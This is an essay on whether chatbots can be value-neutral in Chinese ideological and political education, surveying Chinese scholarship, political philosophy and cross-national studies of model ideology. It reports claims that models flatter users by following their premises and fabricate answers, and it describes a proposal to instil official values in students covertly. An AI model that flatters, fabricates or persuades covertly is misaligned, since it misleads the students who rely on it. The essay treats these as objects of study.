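# Can a Language Model Be Value-Neutral, and Should It Be, in Ideological and Political Education?

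## Ideological and political education, and what "neutral" can mean

Ideological and political education (*sixiang zhengzhi jiaoyu*, usually shortened to *sizheng*) is the state-directed teaching of political theory, values and morals in Chinese schools and universities. All students take it, from the first years of primary school to the doctorate. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, teachers of the subject have been debating what to do with language models, which can explain a doctrine at any hour but often respond to political questions by disclaiming any opinion. Some educators object that a model without a stance cannot teach values, and others doubt that any model lacks one. Both groups use the word "neutral" for several different properties.

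### What the subject covers and what it is for

The short name, *sizheng*, is fairly recent. China Media Project's reference entry *ideological and political education* counts about 766 uses of it in the *People's Daily*, all after 1994, with 700 of them from the years of Xi Jinping's leadership. The teaching is much older. In *思政课是落实立德树人根本任务的关键课程*, a speech to teachers of the subject on 18 March 2019, Xi traced it to the political courses of the Communist Party's revolutionary academies before 1949. He put the number of pupils and students in China at 270 million and allowed no exception for private schools or joint ventures with foreign universities. At Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, one such venture, *Introduction to Mao Zedong Thought and the Theoretical System of Socialism* is a compulsory module. According to its English description, students "establish a correct worldview, outlook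 on life, and values".

In December 2020 the Party's Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Education issued a national plan for the whole subject, *新时代学校思想政治理论课改革创新实施方案* (2020), which took effect with the autumn 2021 intake.

| Stage | Course and time | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Morality and Rule of Law; 6–8% of class hours over the nine years to the end of lower secondary | Moral feeling, including love of the Party, the country and socialism |
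| Lower secondary | The same course, continued | A foundation of ideas, with a stronger awareness of the nation |
| General upper secondary | Ideology and Politics; 6 compulsory credits and 6 in selective courses | Political identification, with heartfelt support for the Party's leadership |
| Undergraduate | Five compulsory courses; 16 credits | A sense of mission and lasting readiness to follow the Party |
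| Postgraduate | 2 compulsory credits for a master's degree, plus at least 1 selective credit; 2 for a doctorate | Study by inquiry into the same body of theory |

The undergraduate courses cover the basic principles of Marxism (3 credits in 2020), Mao Zedong Thought and the theory of socialism with Chinese characteristics (5), modern Chinese history (3), morality and law (3), and current affairs and policy (2). In its national education plan, *教育发展“十五五”规划* (June 2026), the State Council orders universities to carry out a newer course plan in full. Each compulsory course has a single national textbook, and the Party's central leadership gives final approval to the university textbooks.

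Lecturers also teach political values outside the dedicated political courses. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *高校思政课程与课程思政协同育人实践路径研究*, distinguish these courses, which teach Marxist theory openly and systematically, from the practice of weaving the same outlook into other subjects. A literature class, for example, can convey love of country through a classic text. Zhang and Wang also report that some lecturers take this practice to mean adding political slogans to their existing material.

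Xi told the teachers that knowledge is the carrier and values are the purpose, so conveying knowledge alone does not count as success. He set out eight pairs of demands for them to reconcile, and the Ministry of Education's General Office (2025) kept these "eight unities" as the standard for university classrooms in 2025–26. One pair joins political guidance with scholarly argument, so a teacher should persuade by analysis that holds up when students keep asking why, without letting the scholarship weaken the politics. Another joins *guanshu*, literally "pouring in", with questions that lead students to reach the conclusion for themselves. Xi supported *guanshu* by citing Lenin's view that socialist consciousness must reach workers from outside, but he also warned against force-feeding. He expected teachers to believe what they teach, asking how they could otherwise teach it to anyone else.

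The State Council says the education should produce students who are always loyal to the Party, the country, the people and socialism. Liu (2026), in *如何建设大中小学思政课一体化育人体系*, says the core goal during the school years is moral feeling and political identification. Critics abroad call this indoctrination, as in the title of *Political Indoctrination in Chinese Colleges*, which dates the present campaign to a Party conference in December 2016. The disagreement is only partly about what happens in the classroom, since Xi defends *guanshu* as a basic method of Marxist education, while his critics object to a state using it.

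Civics in liberal democracies teaches values as well. Schools in England must promote what the government calls fundamental British values, including democracy and the rule of law. However, the Education Act 1996 forbids them to promote partisan political views and requires them to present opposing views in a balanced way when political issues come up. Rules vary by country, but schools usually commit pupils to a constitutional order and leave them to choose among the parties competing within it. The Chinese subject also commits students to the governing party. Under the 2020 plan, the modern history course should lead them to understand why history and the people were bound to choose Marxism, the Communist Party and the socialist road. Xi wants teachers to welcome hard questions about such conclusions, but the course settles the conclusions in advance. *The Relationship between Ideological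 and Political Education and Students’ Social Responsibility* (Huang, 2025) similarly links Chinese higher education's distance from the Western model to its integration with traditional culture and contemporary politics.

### Where a chatbot's values can come from

*生成式人工智能赋能思想政治教育的价值、问题与对策* (Yan and Qin, 2023) explains why generative AI appeals to the field. Chinese universities had one counsellor for every 171 students in 2022, and a chatbot could tailor its explanations to each student. Which views those explanations favoured would depend on decisions that different people make at different stages.

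In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. The model picks up the habits of that text along with its facts. If most of the passages about elections come from English-language newspapers, the model's default way of discussing elections will tend to resemble theirs, while a collection heavy in Chinese state media would produce a different default. Developers also filter the text, so their views of what is reliable or harmful influence the model before anyone asks it a question.

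Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example conversations. Staff or contractors write good answers or correct another model's answers, and the model is trained to imitate the results. These examples can teach it to give the official account of a historical event, or to decline to name a preferred candidate.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a wide gap means near certainty. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The formula does not separate accuracy from agreeableness. If the raters,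 or the guidelines they work under, favour a certain tone about protest or patriotism, answers in that tone will score higher.

After a model is trained, the company or school that runs the chatbot can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. The prompt might include "present both sides" or "answer in line with the textbook". Many chatbots also search the web or a document collection and give the model the results along with the question. The same model may therefore answer differently depending on whether it draws on approved textbooks or the open web.

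ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on general-purpose models. Some Chinese developers adapt such models with selected texts, prompts and expert review to teach an official set of values. The result is a specialised model for ideological and political education (*sizheng da moxing*). The adaptation happens late, so the specialised model is still built on the general-purpose model's pretraining.

### Senses of "neutral"

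To call a model value-neutral is to claim that it favours no values over others. Nobody can test the claim until it is clear which of these properties the speaker has in mind:

- Technological neutrality: the thesis that a tool has no values of its own and that only its use has. This is a thesis about what kind of thing a model is, so a single balanced answer cannot establish it.
- Taking no position: giving no verdict of one's own on a contested question.
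- Even-handedness: treating opposing sides by the same standard, in length, quality, tone and willingness to help. A chatbot that drafts a speech for one party and refuses the other fails here, even if it never states an opinion.
- Neutrality of aim: not intending to promote one view of the good life over another.
- Neutrality of effect: not in fact making any view more or less likely to be adopted.

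A slant is a measurable tendency of a model's answers to favour one side. Framing is the choice of concepts, facts and comparisons used to present a question, whether or not the answer gives a verdict.

Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect come from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how a state could be neutral among its citizens' religions and philosophies. He also described procedural neutrality, which a state has if it can justify its decisions by a procedure that appeals to no moral values, or only to minimal ones such as impartiality and consistency. A developer who gives each side of every dispute two paragraphs is neutral in roughly this sense. Rawls did not claim procedural neutrality for his own theory, because its principles of justice have moral content. He rejected neutrality of effect as impracticable, since any lasting set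 of institutions helps some ways of life win followers while others fade. He kept neutrality of aim, but only for whole views of what makes life worthwhile, not for the political order itself. A Rawlsian state may therefore teach children their constitutional rights and encourage tolerance, and it has no duty to be neutral between constitutional democracy and its rivals.

Rawls was writing about states, so applying his terms to a chatbot is an analogy. Dai and Xiao (2025) draw this analogy in *Embracing Contradiction*, where they count political neutrality among the concepts that have several yes-or-no tests that no single model can pass together. Other writers go further and argue that political neutrality is impossible. The analogy is clearest for aims. Yan and Qin suggest that for students who resist the subject, a chatbot should work implicitly, through output that reflects official values,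 so that the students absorb the teaching without noticing. A chatbot designed this way would lack neutrality of aim, however mild its tone.

In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture in Munich, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that scholarship can establish facts and show what pursuing a given end would sacrifice, but cannot prove that the end is worth having. He thought lecturers should therefore keep their political verdicts for public meetings, where opponents can answer back, because students have to sit in silence and need the course for their careers. When democracy is discussed at a public meeting, for example, the speaker openly takes sides. In the lecture hall, the same person should compare the forms of democracy, explain how each works and affects people's lives, and contrast them with non-democratic orders, so that students can take a stand based on their own ideals.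 Weber's ideal of value-free scholarship still allowed for values, which he believed determine what scholars find worth studying. He also thought that pushing a view while appearing only to present facts was the least fair method of all.

A chatbot can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a pupil asks whether the voting age should fall to sixteen, and the chatbot gives four strong reasons in favour and one weak reason against, then adds that reasonable people disagree. It has taken no position, but it has not been even-handed. Suppose the developer corrects this, so that each side gets three reasons of equal quality, all about whether sixteen-year-olds are mature enough. That framing puts supporters of the change on the defensive, whereas an answer about young workers who pay tax without a vote would have done the same to opponents. If more pupils oppose the change after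 reading the corrected answer than before, the answer was not neutral in effect, although nobody intended that. A chatbot could also take a position and still present the opposing case at full strength.

### The question about democracy

A harder case is a first-year student at a Chinese university who, while preparing for one of the compulsory courses, asks a chatbot to "compare the Chinese and Western systems of democracy."

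The student's question is close to the centre of the subject. Xi told teachers that students often compare events abroad with conditions at home, that this raises doubts, and that the course has to clear them up. He recommended teaching by comparison, without being closed to foreign things or in awe of them. Democracy is also one of the twelve official core socialist values, which schools must teach and generative AI services in China must uphold, so both systems in the question call themselves democratic.

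Any reply must define democracy before it can compare anything. It can define democracy by competitive elections between parties, or by the official Chinese concept of "whole-process people's democracy", which stresses consultation and practical results under the Party's leadership, or it can explain both and how they differ. It must also choose which countries represent "Western" democracy, since Switzerland with its referendums would make for a different comparison from Britain with its sovereign parliament. It needs evidence, such as how often governments lose power, how fast incomes grow, or what citizens say in polls. Finally, it can give a verdict, leave the verdict to the student, or refer the student to the teacher.

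## The view that a model without a stance cannot teach values

Some scholars in Chinese schools of Marxism hold that ideological and political education exists to bring students to particular convictions, and that a machine without convictions cannot do this. They would say that a chatbot fails to teach if it describes two systems of democracy and lets the student judge between them.

Yan and Qin set out an early and detailed version of this case in *Social Sciences in Guangxi* in 2023. They take three principles from a textbook in the field: teaching must have a direction, seek truth from facts, and work through the teacher's example. They argue that all three suffer when teachers and students rely too heavily on generative AI.

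### Direction

Yan and Qin call direction the first principle of ideological and political education, because every other principle follows from it. They think young people most need guidance when looking for information, since adolescents are drawn to novel and extreme ideas while their outlook on life is taking shape. Yan and Qin point out that none of the many methods educators have proposed, from pouring-in to open discussion, requires the teacher to give up the lead. With a chatbot, the student's interests direct the conversation instead. Yan and Qin expect the answers to narrow towards what the student already likes, so that the student never gives official values fair consideration.

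However, they write that ChatGPT takes on its developers' leanings in training, not that it has no stance. Others in the field make the same criticism of Western companies in particular.

Yue and Chen (2025) make the complaint about a missing stance more clearly in *生成式人工智能赋能思想政治教育的耦合机理、风险挑战与系统构建*, an article in the journal of Zhengzhou University of Light Industry. They observe that a model corrects plain factual errors directly. They argue that on questions about ideas, which have no equally certain standard, it tends to follow the line of thought in the user's prompt. If a student asked why collective effort always holds talented people back, a lecturer in the subject would challenge the premise, but an accommodating chatbot would supply reasons. Yue and Chen describe a loop in which the student gets further from the truth with every question.

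This version of the argument treats the lack of a position as a practical fault, because a model with no view of its own ends up supporting the user's. The claim is plausible, since training on raters' choices can reward agreement. But Yue and Chen offer no transcripts or tests, so they do not show how often this happens or whether it happens more with values than with facts.

### Truth from facts

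In the classroom, the Party maxim "seek truth from facts" means starting from practice and returning to it, and not accepting a claim merely because a superior or a book supports it. Yan and Qin doubt that a chatbot can support this habit. Its training text is of mixed quality, and the company behind it has a commercial reason to please users, so it fills gaps with invented material so that it seems able to answer everything. They add that only users who already know the answer can spot the invention.

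The strength of this objection depends on the model. Yan and Qin were writing about the ChatGPT of 2023, and a newer model that can consult approved textbooks should make fewer of the errors they criticize. They also argue that, whatever the error rate, a student who gets every answer from a machine skips practice, which the Marxist theory of knowledge treats as both the source and the test of knowledge. That is a fair warning about study habits, but it applies equally to a student who only reads.

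### The teacher's example

The third principle comes closest to the claim that a machine cannot teach values at all. Yan and Qin begin with a line from Xi's speech to teachers, that people with faith should be the ones to speak about faith. A person's words and conduct show whether they have faith. A chatbot can answer questions or act as a study companion, but it has no character for students to admire. They repeat an old saying that students must feel close to a teacher before they will believe the lesson. A student who gets a correctly guided answer from a machine may therefore be persuaded "in mouth but not in heart" (*koufu xin bufu*).

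Anyone who argues this concedes that the machine's answer already points in the right political direction. The problem must then be that the student lacks a person who means the answer, not that the answer lacks a stance.

Yan and Qin apply the same standard to lecturers. They ask how a teacher who preaches seeking truth from facts can still set an example after generating the lesson with a chatbot.

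The field traditionally calls the teacher the subject of education and the student its object, but many writers now treat both as subjects who form their views in exchange with each other. In *The Technical Route, Security Risk and Prevention of ChatGPT's Intervention*, Wang (2023) argues that ChatGPT upsets the balance between teacher and student, removes much of what they gain by reasoning together, and leaves the teacher without an emotional role. Wang submitted the article to Shenzhen University's journal in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so it is best read as a forecast.

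This view also appears outside Marxist education. AIEOU's *Why have a human teacher?*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford, defends human teachers because they can take responsibility for what they believe and teach. Generative AI, by contrast, is designed to produce a plausible continuation of a text. Responsibility may be a firmer basis than charisma for defending human teachers, because a student can ask even a dull lecturer why she believes something, and come back a month later to ask whether she still does.

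Closeness to a machine is harder to rule out than Yan and Qin suggest. In *基于 AI“情绪价值”功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理*, Jiang and Zheng (2026), writing from Peking University's administration, report that students now use AI as a life mentor and as a "tree hole" (*shudong*), a place to confide secrets. They see this as a danger because the model is built to please and stands in for missing human contact. Yan and Qin also expected shy students to confide in ChatGPT, but counted it as a benefit because teachers would learn more about them. If students do become attached to a chatbot, they could become more willing to believe what it teaches, as the old saying about closeness and belief implies.

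Researchers could test whether students privately reject what a machine tells them by giving two groups the same explanation of a doctrine, one from a lecturer the students know and the other from a chatbot. Several weeks later, they could ask the students anonymously whether they accept the doctrine and compare the two groups. Yan and Qin do not report such a test.

### Diluted values

Other scholars worry that values will be diluted. In *ChatGPT介入思想政治教育的机遇、挑战与应对*, published in the journal of China West Normal University, Luo (2024) lists risks that begin with the fading of the subject's "value attributes" (*jiazhi shuxing*) and end with a "cooling" of the teaching process, which Luo connects with indifference between people. Zhang Ning and Wang Meng (2024), in *ChatGPT+思想政治教育*, published in Shaoyang University's journal, warn of weaker identification with the mainstream and a drift in values.

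Ou (2025), in *论生成式人工智能赋能高校思想政治教育话语实践*, published in Ningxia University's social science journal, explains more fully how dilution is supposed to happen. Ou argues that the features of the tool hide the values in the teaching, because people judge a tool by its speed and by how well it meets their wishes. A lecturer can now get a lesson's objectives, content, methods and assessment from a single instruction, and Ou expects some lecturers to stop planning around their own students and become bystanders. For students, Ou argues, a system tuned to please them replaces love of country and shared ideals with entertaining fragments.

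In *Ethical Risks and Mitigation Paths of Generative AI* (available in an unofficial English version), Yan Ruifeng links "value dilution" to a lack of time for convictions to settle. A student who constantly adjusts to instant feedback does not get that time. On this account, even a model with impeccable politics could do harm if it answered too quickly and too often.

The most concrete cases come from medical education. In *生成式人工智能赋能中医药院校思政课教学应用探讨* (*中医教育*), He and Li (2026) describe an AI tutor for clinical medicine students that presented the discovery of the malaria drug artemisinin as a story of individual competition. Political courses use the discovery, made by Chinese researchers, to teach the spirit of collective research. He and Li also argue that in a lesson based on a classic text about epidemics, a model trained mainly on medical technique reduces a tradition of collective prevention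 to methods of treatment, leaving out the official value of putting the people first.

In both cases the model takes no position, and the values change through framing alone. A reader could accept every sentence of the competitive story and still come away with a different lesson. This explains dilution better than the general talk of tools and values does, and teachers could check for it by comparing answers with the syllabus. However, He and Li do not name the university or the model, or quote the tutor, so readers cannot tell how much the wording of the question contributed.

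### "Value neutrality" as a defect

Most of these scholars describe the defect without calling it "value neutrality" (*jiazhi zhongli*). *The Generation and Elimination of Hallucinations in AI-enabled Ideological and Political Education* (Yang, *Marxist Theoretical Teaching and Research*, 2025, no. 3) is an exception. In the unofficial English version, Yang warns that educators who revere models such as ChatGPT often overlook "their inherent flaw of 'value neutrality'". Yang does not define the phrase, but the next example is students who use AI as a mobile library of Marxist theory and spend less time on the classic works. This suggests that Yang means a source that supplies doctrine without endorsing it.

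Other papers use "neutrality" in different senses. Yan and Qin deny that ChatGPT can have "technological neutrality". Yue and Chen say that technology is neutral because it cannot make moral judgements, and they use "value neutrality" for an attitude that people find hard to keep up. Shang and Liu (2025) use the term for a Western ideal of technology in their title, *西方“技术的价值中立”理想与国家治理使用中的“卫道”悖论*. "Lack of a stance" is therefore a safer description of the problem than "value neutrality", which is not the field's agreed name for it.

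Yang also uses the phrase in two ways. Yang treats neutrality as a model's inherent flaw, but later in the article tells educators to criticise the "myth" of value neutrality and argues that algorithms are never neutral tools. These claims are consistent only if "neutrality" changes meaning between them. Yang probably means that the flaw is taking no position, and the myth is the belief that an answer without a position favours nobody. These complaints are compatible, because a model can decline to give a verdict while its framing helps one side.

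Yang uses almost the same question about democracy as an example. If a user asks an AI system to compare Chinese and Western democratic systems without specifying a method, Yang says, the system may mechanically list institutional features. Such a list misses what Yang considers the essential attributes of socialist democracy, and may let in Western ideas such as the primacy of procedure. Yang also imagines a model reducing "whole-process people's democracy" to the frequency of elections or the number of participants. These counts cannot express what Yang sees as the point of the concept, that the people are masters of the country.

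Yang offers several explanations. If the training text contains too little Chinese political theory, the model fills the gap with whatever is statistically common. Text from many cultures also makes its position less clear, because the model absorbs incompatible ways of judging the same institution. Yang lists the democracy example under vague instructions, which puts part of the blame on the person asking. A lecturer who asked for a comparison based on the official theory would presumably get a different answer.

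A satisfactory answer might only need to report the official view, or it might also need to assert that this view is true and judge both systems by it. According to the Party's theory, the people are masters of the country under the Party's leadership, and elections are only one part of how they rule. A chatbot can report this without taking a position, and any comparison that left it out would be incomplete. Yang seems to expect the chatbot to assert the theory, since Yang wants AI to be a "firm disseminator of mainstream values". But the charge that the model misses something essential supports only reporting the theory, unless the reader already accepts it.

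### Stating, holding and exemplifying values

The case against the chatbot combines three claims: it cannot state values, it cannot hold them, and it cannot be an example of them.

The claim that a model cannot state values is false, and the scholars' own proposals assume that it can. Yan and Qin want ideological and political education to give AI a "soul". Yang would break the core socialist values down into measurable dimensions and use reinforcement learning to teach a model which values take priority. A general-purpose model is reticent about politics because of choices its developers made in training, and other developers can choose differently. The argument from direction is therefore a reason not to leave a student alone with an unadapted chatbot, but not a reason to reject chatbots altogether.

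Whether a model can hold values is less clear. Yan and Qin write, without arguing for it, that computers cannot generate feelings, so a model's expressions of sympathy deserve at most the label "human-like". The answer depends largely on what holding a value means. If it means acting on the value consistently, even when a user pushes back, then models can do this to varying degrees, and researchers can measure how well they do it. Yue and Chen's complaint about compliant answers would then be a claim that present models do it badly. If it means caring about the value, these papers cannot settle whether a model can. That may not matter for the classroom, since the subject's national textbooks hold no convictions either, and nobody concludes that they have no part in teaching values.

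The claim about teaching by example is the strongest. A lecturer who urges students to work in poor counties, and who once spent five years in one, gives them evidence that a person can live by this advice. A chatbot can give the same advice, but it has no such experience. It can still pass on someone else's example by telling the story of a person who went. Yang has doubts even about this, fearing that a model trained on internet culture will turn the Long March into something like a survival reality show.

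Yang rejects as an illusion the natural division of labour in which the chatbot explains and the teacher inspires. Yang argues that teachers respond to students' doubts and show why an idea matters by explaining it, so teachers who hand over explanation become worse at guiding values, and students absorb less. This agrees with Xi's remark that knowledge is the carrier of values. Whether Yang is right matters a great deal, because this is the only argument here that would extend the objection from the teacher's personal example to the routine work of a lesson.

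Yang states as fact that a model without a stance cannot teach values, and cites no study. The article also says that a "depth-of-inquiry index" may decline and an "index of emotional resonance" may decrease, but it gives no values for either and does not explain how to measure them. The figures it does give concern factual errors. A BBC study found significant problems in more than half of the answers from four AI tools, and in another test ChatGPT produced up to 80% of the 100 false narratives that testers tried to induce. These results support the worry about truth from facts, but they cannot show that a student learns values less well from a machine.

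Much of this literature also lacks classroom data. Yan and Qin, Yue and Chen, and Ou argue from principles, quotations and imagined cases. He and Li describe safeguards in a modern history course and call them effective, but give no results. In a rare exception, Song (2025) gathered the views of both students and lecturers for *ChatGPT in Political Education*. The predictions about cooling and estrangement therefore remain hypotheses, even where the reasoning is good.

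### Can instructions supply a stance?

One reply is to give the chatbot a stance. In *从“通用”到“垂直”*, Zhang and Duan (2026) propose doing so with a specialised model. Some universities already run their own agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers the Paradigm Shift in Ideological and Political Education*, Yuan and Huang mention Tsinghua University's study partner Qing Xiaoda and a political education agent at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, but they still list inaccurate alignment with core values among the problems of teaching with such tools.

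Instructions answer the argument from direction, at least in principle, but they do less to answer the argument from example. An operator who writes a conviction into a system prompt can replace it the same day, and the chatbot will defend the new one just as fluently. A student who knows this has little reason to take the chatbot's firmness as evidence of anything. Human teachers can also be insincere, and a lecturer in a compulsory course has professional reasons to express the approved view. But students see a lecturer over a whole term, in and out of class, and have some chance of noticing when the lecturer's words and conduct do not match.

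### What a list of views can teach

Another reply accepts that the chatbot takes no position but argues that students still learn from it. It holds that a student who has read the best case for each system of democracy knows what the dispute is about and can no longer mistake one side's assumptions for common sense.

Several of the same scholars see some use in a model that presents a range of views. Yue and Chen advise teachers to use open prompts in class discussions, so that the model produces varied views and students think more broadly, and to keep closed prompts for checking what students have learned. Ou credits generative AI with bringing back Socratic-style dialogue and suggests using it to prepare material for debates. Students in He and Li's proposal would debate whether to abolish or protect traditional Chinese medicine, a real controversy of the Republican period. Zhang and Duan,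 discussing research more than teaching, say that a range of viewpoints prompts users to think divergently before absorbing the material critically.

Xi's demands for comparison and questioning leave room for such exercises, but ideological and political education treats the list as a step towards a fixed conclusion. If the list is open-ended, someone still has to lead students to that conclusion. In a course that aims only at informed judgement, the list might be enough. Whether a model without a stance can teach values therefore depends on whether a school considers them taught once students understand them and can reason about them, or only once students have adopted them.

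Some researchers have challenged this view by examining what such lists contain. In *ChatGPT的涉华话语构建*, a discourse analysis in a journal of South China Normal University, they asked ChatGPT about key terms of Chinese socialism and studied the wording of its replies. ChatGPT often presented points for and against and then summed up, and it attributed claims to unnamed others. The researchers concluded that this pattern made the text more persuasive while concealing an ideological position. The study covers one model and one group of topics, and whether a summary conceals a position is partly a matter of interpretation. But if the researchers are right, a student who receives a balanced-looking list on democracy has still been given a stance, in a form that is harder to argue with than a lecturer's.

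## The view that models carry the values of those who make them

Many critics of chatbots in the classroom argue that a model favours the values of the companies, countries and texts it comes from, even when it appears neutral. Chinese scholars make this argument mostly against ChatGPT. Researchers in Belgium, Hong Kong and the United States have since compared models from several countries. Their results support part of the argument and complicate the rest.

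### Whether a tool can favour anyone

People who call a chatbot neutral often rely on the thesis of technological neutrality, which holds that a kitchen knife is neutral whether a cook or a murderer uses it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He argued that only people hold values, and that anyone who inspects a bridge will find building materials but no values.

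Pitt chose bridges because of the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who had attacked the thesis in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner's best-known example is a set of low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York. Relying on a biography of their builder, Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses kept them low to block buses, and so kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from his beaches. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the rules already barred buses from the parkways.

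Another of Winner's examples does not depend on anyone's motives. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers, but the machine still favoured large growers, and no owner could change that by using it considerately. It had neutrality of aim, at least between large and small farms, but not neutrality of effect.

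The neutrality thesis fits language models less well than knives, because models produce sentences, which can praise or accuse. A student who asks what a protest movement wanted chooses the topic, but the model supplies the wording, such as "activists" or "rioters". Pitt could still say that the model holds no values and only passes on those of the people who wrote its training text and adjusted its answers, but this would concede most of the critics' point. For a school, whether a model's answers favour some values matters more than whether the model itself holds any. Researchers can measure which values the answers favour without settling the philosophical dispute.

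Some Chinese ethicists have turned Winner's position into a programme for designers. *Moralizing Technology*, an article on large models, starts from the political, gender and racial biases in training text and human labelling. It proposes deliberately building moral ideas into the technology through value-sensitive design and stronger audits of algorithms. This assumes that design can favour some values over others.

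### The charge against ChatGPT

Shang and Liu (2025), in *The Western Ideal of “Technological Neutrality” and the “Guardian” Paradox*, say that the West stresses the neutrality of technology when it wants to sell its products around the world, and that nobody should take this neutrality on trust. In their account, ChatGPT defends the institutions and ideas of Western government, protects the highest interests of Western states, and is dismissive and hostile towards the systems of countries not on friendly terms with the West. Their one exception is that the technology excludes nobody when it serves individual users.

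The exception matters in a classroom because students are individual users, and a chatbot that treats its users even-handedly may not be even-handed about the subjects they raise. For example, it could help a Chinese student plan an essay as readily as it helps an American student, yet still describe China's institutions unfavourably.

Yan Ruifeng places the cause earlier, in the training text, and writes that ChatGPT's comes mainly from "Western value systems", so mainstream Western values dominate its answers. A model could also pick up money worship, extreme liberalism or "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that deny its achievements. Yan calls the resulting influence on students "soft indoctrination" and expects teaching software to pass on cultural biases without anyone noticing. The algorithm's designers also add their own leanings, which Yan traces to ethical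 schools such as utilitarianism.

Yan does not measure the training text. About half of the web is in English, according to estimates from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. But English-language pages do not share one set of values, since they include defences of the Chinese government and attacks on the American one. To support the argument, Yan needs evidence about what models write.

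If models carry the values of those who make them, a country can change those values by making its own models. Liu and Zhao (2024) draw roughly this conclusion in *The Ideological Risks of ChatGPT and Its Countermeasures*. They see technological monopoly as a threat to China's ideological security, and their first remedy is for China to develop the core technology itself. Comparisons between Chinese and American models test whether that would be enough.

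### Political figures and world news

Hu and Yan (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 write commentaries on the top ten international news stories of each year from 2012 to 2023, and they varied the values that the prompts assigned to the models. This produced 720 commentaries on 120 stories, an average of three per story from each model.

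Hu and Yan found that the models' "native values" differed clearly by country. The Chinese model came closer to the values that China officially promotes, while the American model was better at writing from values assigned in the prompt. Because the experiment used only one model per country, it cannot separate the influence of the country from that of the company. Both models are also several generations old, so the numbers are now only of historical interest.

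In a much larger study from Ghent University, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in late 2024, including six from the United States, four from China, three from Russia and two from Arab countries. They asked each model to tell them about each of 3,991 politically relevant people, in as many of the six official United Nations languages as the model supported. They avoided opinion questionnaires because a model's answers to these can change with small changes in wording.

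In a new conversation, the researchers showed the model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-grade scale from "very negative" to "very positive". In the published example, Claude described Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, and then rated its own description as neutral. The researchers also checked each description against a Wikipedia summary to avoid scoring descriptions of the wrong person.

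They labelled the people with 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's grades for each tag. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups comparatively favourably. Chinese models rated critics of China especially unfavourably. Answering in Chinese also made models more favourable to China's supporters and harsher on its critics.

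In the preprint of the study, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models gave much higher ratings mostly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models did so mostly for Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. A student preparing for a course on modern Chinese history would therefore find different people presented favourably depending on the chatbot. However, the two groups of models differed in both country and language, so the comparison shows only the combined effect, not how much comes from the maker.

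Models from the same country also differed. Alibaba's Qwen rated people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups more favourably than other Chinese models did, and Baidu's model did the same for people associated with economic strategy and central planning. Google's and xAI's models differed in a similar way within the United States. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models differ because Baidu aims at the home market, while Alibaba wants to compete on international leaderboards. If this explanation is right, the customers a company hopes to win also affect its model's values.

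The method has some weaknesses. The model that writes a description also grades it, so the score reflects both how warmly it writes and how it judges warmth. The list of people contains too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans. The researchers compare models only with each other and deliberately avoid naming a neutral point, so they can show that one model is warmer than another towards a Hong Kong activist, but not which of them is fair. Tijl De Bie, who led the work, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but become important because so many people use the models.

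### American morals in Chinese models

A study from Hong Kong seems to contradict this view. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people had already answered. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how well 36 statements describe them, for example that children should learn loyalty to their country. The other was a part of the World Values Survey in which people rate how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism.

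For the comparison, the researchers used answers to the moral questionnaire from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, and answers to the World Values Survey from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans. They gave each model both surveys in English and in Chinese, with instructions to answer as a Chinese person, as an American or with no stated nationality, and repeated every combination 20 times.

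The researchers treated a set of answers as a list of numbers. They first rescaled each list so that its average was 0, because some people give high ratings to everything. Then they compared a person's list *a* with a model's list *b* by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the person and the model rank and space the items the same way, around 0 if their answers are unrelated, and −1 if their answers are opposite.

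All 20 models were more similar to the Americans than to the Chinese. On the World Values Survey, the average gap in similarity was 0.30, and it was slightly smaller for Chinese models (roughly 0.29) than for American ones (0.32). On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no evidence that origin made a difference when they gave the models no nationality. Matching a model's language or assigned nationality to the people in the comparison raised similarity by about 0.04 on the World Values Survey and by less than 0.02 on the questionnaire.

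A few topics produced much of the gap. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, models and Americans gave high ratings to statements about care, or avoiding harm to others, while the Chinese participants gave them only average ratings.

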